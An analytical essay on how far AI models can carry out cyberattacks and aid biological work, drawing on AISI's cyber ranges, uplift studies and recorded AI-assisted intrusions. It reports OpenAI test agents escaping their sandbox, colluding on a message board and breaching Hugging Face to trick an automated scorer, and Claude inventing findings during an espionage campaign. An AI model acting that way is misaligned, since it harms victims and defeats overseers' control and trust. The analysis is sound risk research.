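The new range, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route for the model to find. The aim was to test whether a model could discover a way through by itself, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra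 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved the range. The table lists these results alongside those from the earlier ranges.

| Reported | Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
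| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. A model with a true success rate below 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in twelve runs out of twelve, but such a streak doesn't prove that a model always succeeds.

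GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares solving a test with building one. AISI's results for Zero Energy don't include a human attacker's time.

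AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An AFP story published by Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), also reported that the pace of progress had surprised the institute. De Zoete did not say how long AISI had expected the range to last, so the size of the error can't be measured. But the people who designed the network, who had more data on model progress than almost anyone outside the AI companies, had again underestimated how quickly models would improve. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

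The completion rates alone were little help in predicting that the next model would solve the range. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, and its successor succeeded in every run that finished. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts, so the true gap between the two models may be smaller than the gap in their completion rates.

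Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Ranges with a planted route mainly test whether a model can find and follow a path that a human designer laid out. In Zero Energy, the models also had to work out whether a path existed. That extra difficulty could have become the new bottleneck after models solved The Last Ones, but it did not for the Astra models on this network.

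AISI said that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and executing new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This seems to conflict with Irregular's September finding of no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The two organisations most likely have different standards for what counts as hardened. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, so it would be better protected than a weakly defended company, but not necessarily as hard to attack as the most secure real software.

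### What the ranges leave out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests and states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on higher-risk cyber requests and, according to Thesis9, reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

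The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding. A model could therefore make mistakes that a defender would notice and try again. The tests don't show whether it could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage while a security team tried to stop it.

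This omission matters because hiding was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's tests. Its perfect completion rate could therefore fall sharply on a defended network, and measuring any drop would require testing it on a defended range.

The models also began inside the network. AISI designed its earlier ranges to start at the point of initial access. In Zero Energy, the starting position was partly accidental, because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Thesis9 reports that AISI described this as a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

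Strictly speaking, then, none of these results is end-to-end. Zero Energy puts the chance of finishing from a foothold close to 1 for one undefended network, but does not measure the chance of getting in. The range is therefore weaker support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating than AISI's wording suggests, because the relevant part of that rating's definition refers to end-to-end attacks. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from an existing foothold.

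Other simplifications could raise or lower the result. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer possible ways through. They also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this kind of network, but the same models might do worse on defended ones.

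### Agents and people on the same challenges

AISI's ranges test what models can do without people, but they don't measure how much models help a person with little skill. The research organisation RAND tried to measure that in 2025 with an uplift study. It gave people up to eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges, with leading models from August 2025 available as chatbots. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and the uplift was not statistically significant. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among those with some cybersecurity background.

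In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the human overseers did little except deal with unresponsive processes.

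The most likely reason for the difference is that the agent did the work itself in 2026, while participants in 2025 had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out, notice what had gone wrong and describe the problem to the chatbot. If the human was the bottleneck, a study of chatbots could correctly find almost no uplift and still be a poor guide to what the same person could achieve with an agent a few months later.

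The comparison can't prove this, because the models had also improved between the two tests. RAND did not run a second trial with novices. Sperisen and colleagues inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, which is plausible, but they did not observe it. They saw one model build on another model's progress on a target, which saved time and money. They present this as a new risk, but it also means that at least one of the quick, cheap solutions was not produced from scratch.

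Opus 4.6 was one of the models that made the RAND challenges look easy, yet it failed to finish AISI's The Last Ones in ten attempts. This contrast is better evidence than AISI's three flags that long sequences were a separate obstacle in early 2026, though the steps in the range may have been harder than RAND's puzzles. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that such puzzles may be close to saturation and that AISI's undefended ranges would likely follow, and they called for tests with active defenders. Eight months after the agents' April results, Zero Energy has made such tests more urgent.

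### Are the range results overstated?

Doubts about the results began with Mythos Preview. Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated its abilities, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement came from confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the version released to partners was much stronger. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also near the maximum, which hid the difference.

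Epoch AI then combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On it, the released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. This is good evidence of a real jump, but it isn't a fully independent check on AISI's results, because the index includes AISI's ranges and capture-the-flag challenges. Large gains on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer benchmarks of real software flaws, are more useful as an independent check.

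The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws in source code. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, got one low-severity flaw and four false positives from Mythos Preview, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI accepted that the surge in reported flaws after April might owe a lot to spending, as Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search. None of this undermines the range results, because a model can be no better than its predecessors at finding a flaw in well-audited code and still be much better at completing a long operation.

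AISI has two replies to another objection, that simulated networks are artificial and models succeed on them because the designers leave something to find. First, one model found a real weakness outside AISI's ranges, for under £150 in tokens. The weakness depended on five linked steps, and AISI judged that a routine review would probably have missed it. Second, Zero Energy had no planted route. These replies largely answer the complaint about planted routes, but not the complaint about missing defenders, which AISI and RAND both share with the sceptics.

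NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned on 1 December, before that gap had closed, that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. This seems sensible advice for defenders, who need time to prepare and can't wait for a conclusive experiment, but it should not count as additional evidence about what the models can do.

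Sceptics can also point to the record of attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is weak evidence against the range results, because developers had restricted access to some of the strongest models and many people who could attack choose not to. In November, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*), but this is similarly limited as evidence for the range results, because the attacks involved only familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models.

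## Which stages people still performed in recorded AI-assisted intrusions

AISI tested models in simulated networks where they started with a foothold and no defenders were watching. Recorded intrusions are evidence of how AI performs in real networks, where it has to get in first and defenders may notice. They also show which parts of the work attackers give to AI and which they still do themselves.

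### AI as an assistant in early 2025

In early 2025, people ran the attacks and used AI to work faster. Google studied how state-backed hacking groups used its Gemini models and published the results that January. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025), the groups mostly wanted help with common tasks such as reconnaissance, vulnerability research and writing content. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that they failed to find new techniques or vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed 12,000 recorded attempts and likewise thought that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

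These habits are only weak evidence of what the models could do. The Center for Internet Security's *The Evolving Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Cyber Threat Landscape* (2025) attributed the limited adoption to technical barriers, defences and the reliability of conventional attacks. An attacker whose existing method works has little reason to switch, even if AI could do the job.

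*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by stage. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 84 percent of the users sought help with evading defences, and 69 percent with developing tools, mostly malware. Only 54 users (6.5 percent) used AI to move between machines inside a network.

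The 6.5 percent figure for moving through networks is a share of all 832 accounts, but only people who have already broken into a network can move through it. If just 100 of the 832 users ever got in, more than half of those used AI for this stage, so the low figure doesn't show that AI was bad at it. Much of the evasion work consisted of making tools harder to detect before an attack, so the evasion figure doesn't show that models could stay hidden in a live network.

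AI use shifted slightly towards live operations during the year. Tool development fell by 12 percent between the first and second halves, while searches for user accounts inside a target rose by 8.9 percent. The share of users Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher grew from 33 to 56 percent, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

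One group in that dataset had gone much further. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

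Claude explored the targets' systems, found and exploited weaknesses, moved through networks and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that it did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. People kept four decisions for themselves:

- which organisations to target
- whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation
- whether to use stolen logins to go deeper into a network, particularly into sensitive systems
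- which data to take and keep

These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was between 1 and 14 percent.

If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets, but an attack might still fail without their part. These percentages therefore don't measure how close the campaign was to running by itself. Anthropic inferred its estimate from the pace and pattern of activity. The estimate covers tactical work but not the effort of building the software that ran the campaign.

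The essential human work probably included checking Claude's results, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign seems to conflict with laboratory tests from the same period, in which models did badly on long operations. As late as February 2026, the model that Irregular tested completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. The likely explanation is that the group had built software to divide the operation into small tasks, record progress and move from one phase to the next, so Claude could do most of the work without keeping track of the whole operation. Linking the stages was therefore less of an obstacle for this attacker than one would expect from testing the model alone.

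Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published no technical traces that outsiders could look for in their own systems. It also has a commercial interest, since it recommends Claude for cyber defence. The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available tools, which made the campaign look like automation of known methods. Most of the attacks apparently failed.

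The lack of outside evidence is a good reason to treat the 80 to 90 percent figure as Anthropic's estimate rather than a measurement. The use of ordinary tools is a weaker objection, because Anthropic's main claim was about who did the work, not how new the methods were. The low success rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave no comparable rate for a group working without AI and did not break the failures down by stage. Anthropic was also banning accounts during its ten-day investigation, which may have ended some attacks early.

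### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Ten months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end", using an unknown model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of real software flaws, with both models set to refuse fewer cyber requests.

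The agents first escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment and reached the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test, got into its systems, moved through its internal network and copied private data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test, according to a summary quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

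No person chose Hugging Face as the target, approved the break-in or selected the data. The agents therefore made all four decisions that people had kept for themselves in the espionage campaign. They also started outside Hugging Face's network, so the incident includes initial access.

OpenAI's decisions still made the intrusion possible. The company gave the agents a hacking task, switched off safeguards and let some of them use far more computation than its public products allow. It also missed chances to stop them. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff made some fixes and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the intrusion began.

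The number of agents probably mattered a great deal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an examination of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents were communicating on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Using many agents has the same effect as retrying many times. If each of 700 agents had an independent 0.5 percent chance of finding a way in, at least one would succeed about 97 percent of the time. One agent's discovery could also help all the others.

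This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a real intrusion yet failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range. The research model carried out most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing an exploit already in use, but its attempts to get broader access failed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra, the model that later solved Zero Energy, was not involved. OpenAI argued that the incident confirmed in the real world the abilities AISI had measured on its ranges. That is reasonable, but tests that count separate attempts could also underestimate what a large group of agents can do by sharing discoveries.

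Both companies initially concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing tasks they had judged impossible. Many of the tasks may well have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

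Whether the last stage of the attack succeeded depends on the motive. OpenAI stated that the agents achieved their objectives, but Wijk and colleagues attributed a fall in activity on 12 July partly to a lack of results that would help trick the scorer. The agents took data, but it may not have included what they needed.

The agents also faced real defenders. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion and its staff stopped it, but only after the agents had taken data. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the incident until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. Models were weak at evasion in Irregular's tests, but that didn't protect Hugging Face. A faster response might have, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

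OpenAI described the environments that its agents attacked as hardened. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes much of the agents' success to familiar security lapses, though it considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new. The lapses don't explain everything, because the agents also found previously unknown software flaws, but a company with fewer lapses might have been much harder to breach.

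This incident is better documented than the 2025 campaign because the victim and the agents' developer reconstructed it from separate records. Wijk and colleagues also received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI. Their independence was limited because they had only six days on site and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They reported that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

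### Criminal and state misuse in 2026

OpenAI's agents had advantages that an outside attacker would not have had. The research model was never available to the public, and the agents ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product set-up could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the earlier rate. The experiments measured how often models attack on their own initiative, so they don't show how well the safeguards would stop a person trying to misuse the models. Criminals also have to turn stolen data into money without getting caught, a stage the agents did not have to complete.

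Deliberate misuse has become more automated. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) found that a person was still typically involved and that AI was not running whole campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. All of these attackers used Claude models below Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

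AI agents did nearly all of the work when criminals who had breached a software provider took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A Russian espionage group automated much of its operation, from building tools to stealing data, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the automation. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI system kept looking for weaknesses while the operators were away, but they still took part in live intrusions, focusing on victims in China.

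Anthropic concluded from such cases that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases of the students and of a lone activist who ran a campaign against European political organisations are good evidence that small groups can now attempt a lot. But case reports have no control group, and some of these people may already have been skilled. One of the students had been an intern at a security company.

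### Ability, caution or choice

The table compares who did the main work at each broad stage.

| Stage | Early 2025 | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's 2026 cases | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | People | People | AI |
| Reconnaissance | People, with AI help | AI | Mostly AI | AI |
| Getting in | People, with AI help | AI, after human approval | Mostly AI | AI |
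| Moving through the network | People | AI, after human approval | AI, sometimes with people | AI |
| Deciding what to take | People | AI sorted, people decided | AI collected, people reviewed | AI |

Reconnaissance moved to AI first, and the hands-on work inside networks followed. People kept the decisions at the beginning and end of the operation longest, but probably not because AI was unable to make them. Choosing a target depends on what the attacker wants, and a spy agency would gain little from letting a model pick its priorities. OpenAI's agents chose a target that suited their own aim, which shows they could make such a choice, but not that they would choose well for someone else.

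The approvals in the espionage campaign look more like caution. A review of 2 to 10 minutes is too short to repeat hours of work, but long enough to stop an action that might expose the operation. Anthropic did not report how often the operators refused, so it is unclear how much the reviews mattered. If the operators nearly always agreed, removing the approvals would have changed little.

Checking results is the clearest case of a person making up for something AI did badly, but AI had begun to do this task too by 2026. At Hugging Face, one agent reproduced another's discovery before hundreds of others adopted it. One of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 cases used an automated process that retested findings before accepting them. A model's false claims are much less of a problem if another agent can easily test them. This works best for claims with a clear answer, such as whether a login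 works, and less well for judging whether a stolen document is valuable.

### Reporting bias

These cases are not a representative sample of AI-assisted attacks, because someone has to detect an attack, recognise the role of AI in it and decide to publish. An AI developer can see what people do with its own models, but not what they do with a competitor's model or with an open-weight model on their own computers. Victims see the intruder's actions but often can't tell which model produced them, or whether AI was involved at all. Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder was using a commercial model or an open-weight one. If OpenAI had not come forward, the incident would probably have been recorded as an attack by an unknown criminal or state group.

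Uneven detection can also make attacks seem more or less autonomous on average than they are. Suppose AI runs 50 of 1,000 misuse operations almost alone. Developers catch 60 percent of these because they are unusually fast, but only 10 percent of the other 950. The known cases would then include 30 autonomous operations and 95 others, so the autonomous share would be 24 percent of known cases but only 5 percent of the real total. The bias would go the other way if the people behind the most autonomous attacks mainly used open-weight models that no developer can monitor.

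Published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites a broader count by the security company CrowdStrike, in which attacks by groups that use AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025. Most of those attacks still relied on existing methods, though, and a group that uses AI for some of its work may carry out many attacks in which AI makes no difference.

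When defenders stop an intrusion early, they also prevent anyone from learning whether the attackers would have failed at a later stage. Anthropic banned the accounts in its cases, so some operations ended before the attackers could try everything they had planned. Google reported in 2026 that its early discovery of an exploit may have prevented a criminal group from using it in a wide-scale attack.

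Incident records are therefore much better evidence that AI can complete a stage than that it can't. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a group of agents can choose a real target and break into it without direction. None of the deliberate attacks described here went that far. Attackers may not be able to do this yet, they may prefer to stay in control, or such attacks may have gone undetected.

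## Biology on a computer: planning and troubleshooting

A network intrusion happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can in principle carry out all of it. Making a biological weapon requires a wet lab as well. A language model can help plan the work and advise the person doing it, but someone still has to get the materials and do the experiments. How much danger the advice adds depends on whether a lack of knowledge had been stopping people.

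### Knowledge, skill and organisation

Past bioweapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, showed that information and expertise were not enough to develop these weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) described a common belief that knowledge about them passes easily from one group to another. If that were true, finding the right information would be most of an attacker's task. Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), argues that developing such weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results however much a government spends.

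Part of the explanation is that written instructions are incomplete. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, quotes its argument that a document can contain only what someone can put into words. Scientists also adapt standard methods without recording the changes, so a method usually reaches a new laboratory with someone who can demonstrate it. Researchers call this practical know-how tacit knowledge. Poor organisation was another barrier. Secrecy, rigid planning and political interference hampered the Soviet programme so badly that staff sometimes faked results, and the American programme suffered from poor coordination and low priority.

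Even so, the Soviet programme produced biological agents by the ton, so these barriers evidently slowed a determined state but did not stop it. A small group would avoid the bureaucracy but have far fewer skilled people.

The lack of attacks can't show how hard each stage is. It is sometimes taken as further evidence that the work is hard, but it could also mean that very few people want to try. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) is a review by someone who had often lectured on how easy such weapons are to make. Audiences almost always asked why no large-scale attack had happened, and the lecturer never had a satisfying answer.

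*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of weapons-related knowledge in AI models, defends the importance of knowledge against the objection that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck. It makes three arguments:

- Laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken the other barriers.
- Some knowledge helps a person get past obstacles at other stages.
- Knowing about a more dangerous threat raises the expected harm even if the chance of success stays the same.

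The argument about automation follows from multiplying the chances of success at each stage. Help with planning adds little risk when hardly anyone can carry out the plan, but it adds much more once automation makes the laboratory work easier.

AI may also reduce the need for practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) predicts that laboratory robots will make "somatic" (physical) tacit knowledge less necessary in the longer term. It also suggests that AI agents could let a few people do work that once required a large team, and large teams are hard to keep secret. Other tacit knowledge, such as recognising what has gone wrong, is easier to put into words, so a good adviser can supply some of it on request even if no manual contains it.

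The two sides are partly thinking of different attackers, since a beginner lacks hands-on skill as well as knowledge. For complete weapons programmes, the historical evidence supports the side that emphasises skill and organisation, because it comes from what programmes achieved. It is a weaker guide to the present, since none of those programmes had an adviser that could answer follow-up questions at any hour.

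### Models pass the experts

AI models first outscored biology experts on AISI's written test of biological knowledge at the start of 2024. The test had more than 280 open-ended questions, and the experts held PhDs or had equivalent professional experience. The experts averaged 38 percent. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60 percent higher, or about 61 percent, so they still got many questions wrong.

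Troubleshooting is closer to what a person in a laboratory needs. The first model to beat the experts at it appeared in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every leading model that AISI tested could do so. The best scored a little over 80 percent, compared with 44 percent for the experts. Models first beat experts on problems presented as photographs a year later, in mid-2025. These tests cover some of the know-how that written manuals leave out, but a correct diagnosis doesn't give anyone the skill to fix the problem.

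AISI also ran an uplift study in which non-experts wrote a plan for a difficult piece of laboratory work, using either a leading AI model or the internet alone. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is less than 4.7 times the chance. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, this odds ratio would mean that 34 percent of the AI group did. The AI group's rate would be 82 percent, only 1.6 times as high, if half the internet group had succeeded. AISI's report gives the ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell how much AI raised the chance of success. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as "almost five times more likely", which overstates it unless success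 was very rare without AI.

AISI also reported that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This suggests that AI helped, but the report gives no success rate for people without AI, and the heavier users may have been more persistent or careful.

On a computer-based design task, models had become good at finding the components but struggled to assemble a complete design in the right order. This resembles the cyber results from the same month, in which models did much better on separate tasks than on long sequences.

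### Zhang and colleagues' 57 novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on a wider range of problems. "In silico" means done on a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and they worked on eight sets of tasks in two groups:

- Ten people, mostly from fields such as literature, film and psychology, answered questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so the comparison partly cancels out differences in ability.
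- Forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on the other two sets, which involved longer problems and coding. The researchers assigned each of them to work either with AI or without it.

People working without AI could search the internet but had to avoid AI-generated search summaries. Those with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

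AI raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks. The headline figure of 4.16 is again an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87); accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high. Scores were low partly because several sets required participants to select every correct statement and no incorrect one, so someone who understood most of a problem could still score zero on it.

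Novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of the eight question sets, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while experts scored 22 percent. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the comparison isn't evidence that AI made novices as good as experts.

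The exception was the longest task, a multi-part planning problem with a 13-hour limit. People without AI averaged 58 percent and people with it 53 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI probably didn't help because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Participants had to interpret the paper but didn't have to find it, which removed much of the help AI could have given. The explanation is plausible, but only 15 people did the task, too few to detect anything but a large benefit. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

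Although this exception is only one of eight results, it matters because the task was the closest in the study to planning a whole project. If the explanation is right, AI helped mainly by finding information, and an attacker who already had the right document would have gained little from AI. However, Zhang and colleagues also analysed the participants' written notes and concluded that AI may have helped more by correcting serious errors than by finding or explaining information. That estimate is very imprecise, so the study does not establish which kind of help mattered.

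The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. The person was apparently the limiting factor, as in RAND's cyber study, where people with chatbots struggled on puzzles that an agent later solved alone. On one set of very difficult general questions, however, novices with AI beat even the best model working alone.

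Several features of the study limit how far the results apply to real attackers. Ten people produced the results on six of the eight sets. Some participants had experience testing AI models, which a typical beginner would not have. Most of those answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a strong motive.

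Zhang and colleagues also reported that about 90 percent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They took this as evidence that safeguards barely reduce misuse. That inference is too strong, because the figure counts people who didn't mention a problem, and many of their questions may not have looked harmful enough to trigger a refusal. When the researchers gave the longest task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it.

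### From a written plan to a working experiment

Neither study required anyone to make anything. AISI used AI models to grade the plans on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential part was missing. Scientists then tried selected plans in a wet lab to check the scores. This check makes the results better evidence than scores alone, but it does not show that novices could have carried out their own plans.

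A plan can contain every essential part and still fail because one of them is wrong. Suppose a plan has 20 details that all have to be right, and each has a 95 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about 36 percent of such plans would work as written. A grader who checks only that each part is present could pass nearly all of them.

Graders can also misjudge what would work. Anthropic intends to retire one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that a passing design would work in reality. The test's scoring may also reject valid approaches.

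One weakness of laboratory checks is that the result depends on who does the work. A trained scientist may correct a small mistake in the plan without thinking, while a beginner following the same plan gets stuck. Whoever follows the plan must also be able to obtain what it requires and recognise when a step has failed.

However, written tests may underestimate how much a model helps, because a person in a laboratory can describe a failure to it, get advice and try again. A 2025 trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory set out to test whether this makes up for inexperience. Such trials are rare, partly because weapons treaties and national security law restrict what researchers may test, as Bengio and colleagues explain.

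### Developers' tests in 2025 and 2026

AI developers had to choose safeguards before this question had an answer. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) announced that the company would treat the product as having "High" biological capability, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Because both decisions were precautionary, they are weak evidence that AI had already unlocked a stage.

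By September 2026 the wording was firmer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the specialists whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing new weapons. The card's summary says that Mythos 5.1 has the lower capability, but the detailed section says only that Anthropic is treating the model as having it, to be conservative. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the higher threshold.

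Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on a version of the virology test that Zhang and colleagues used, compared with an expert average of 22 percent. Zhang's novices had scored 28 percent with help from 2025 models. The versions may differ slightly, but a novice who copied the newer model's answers would probably have scored about twice as high. Mythos 5.1 also scored 81 and 87 percent on two long planning tasks, above the 80 percent that Anthropic considers notable.

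Human reviewers were less impressed. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Ratings varied widely. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it 0.

The model presented overly optimistic plans, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and readily revised its advice when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. A model with a high average score can therefore be much less useful to beginners than to experts, who need the help less.

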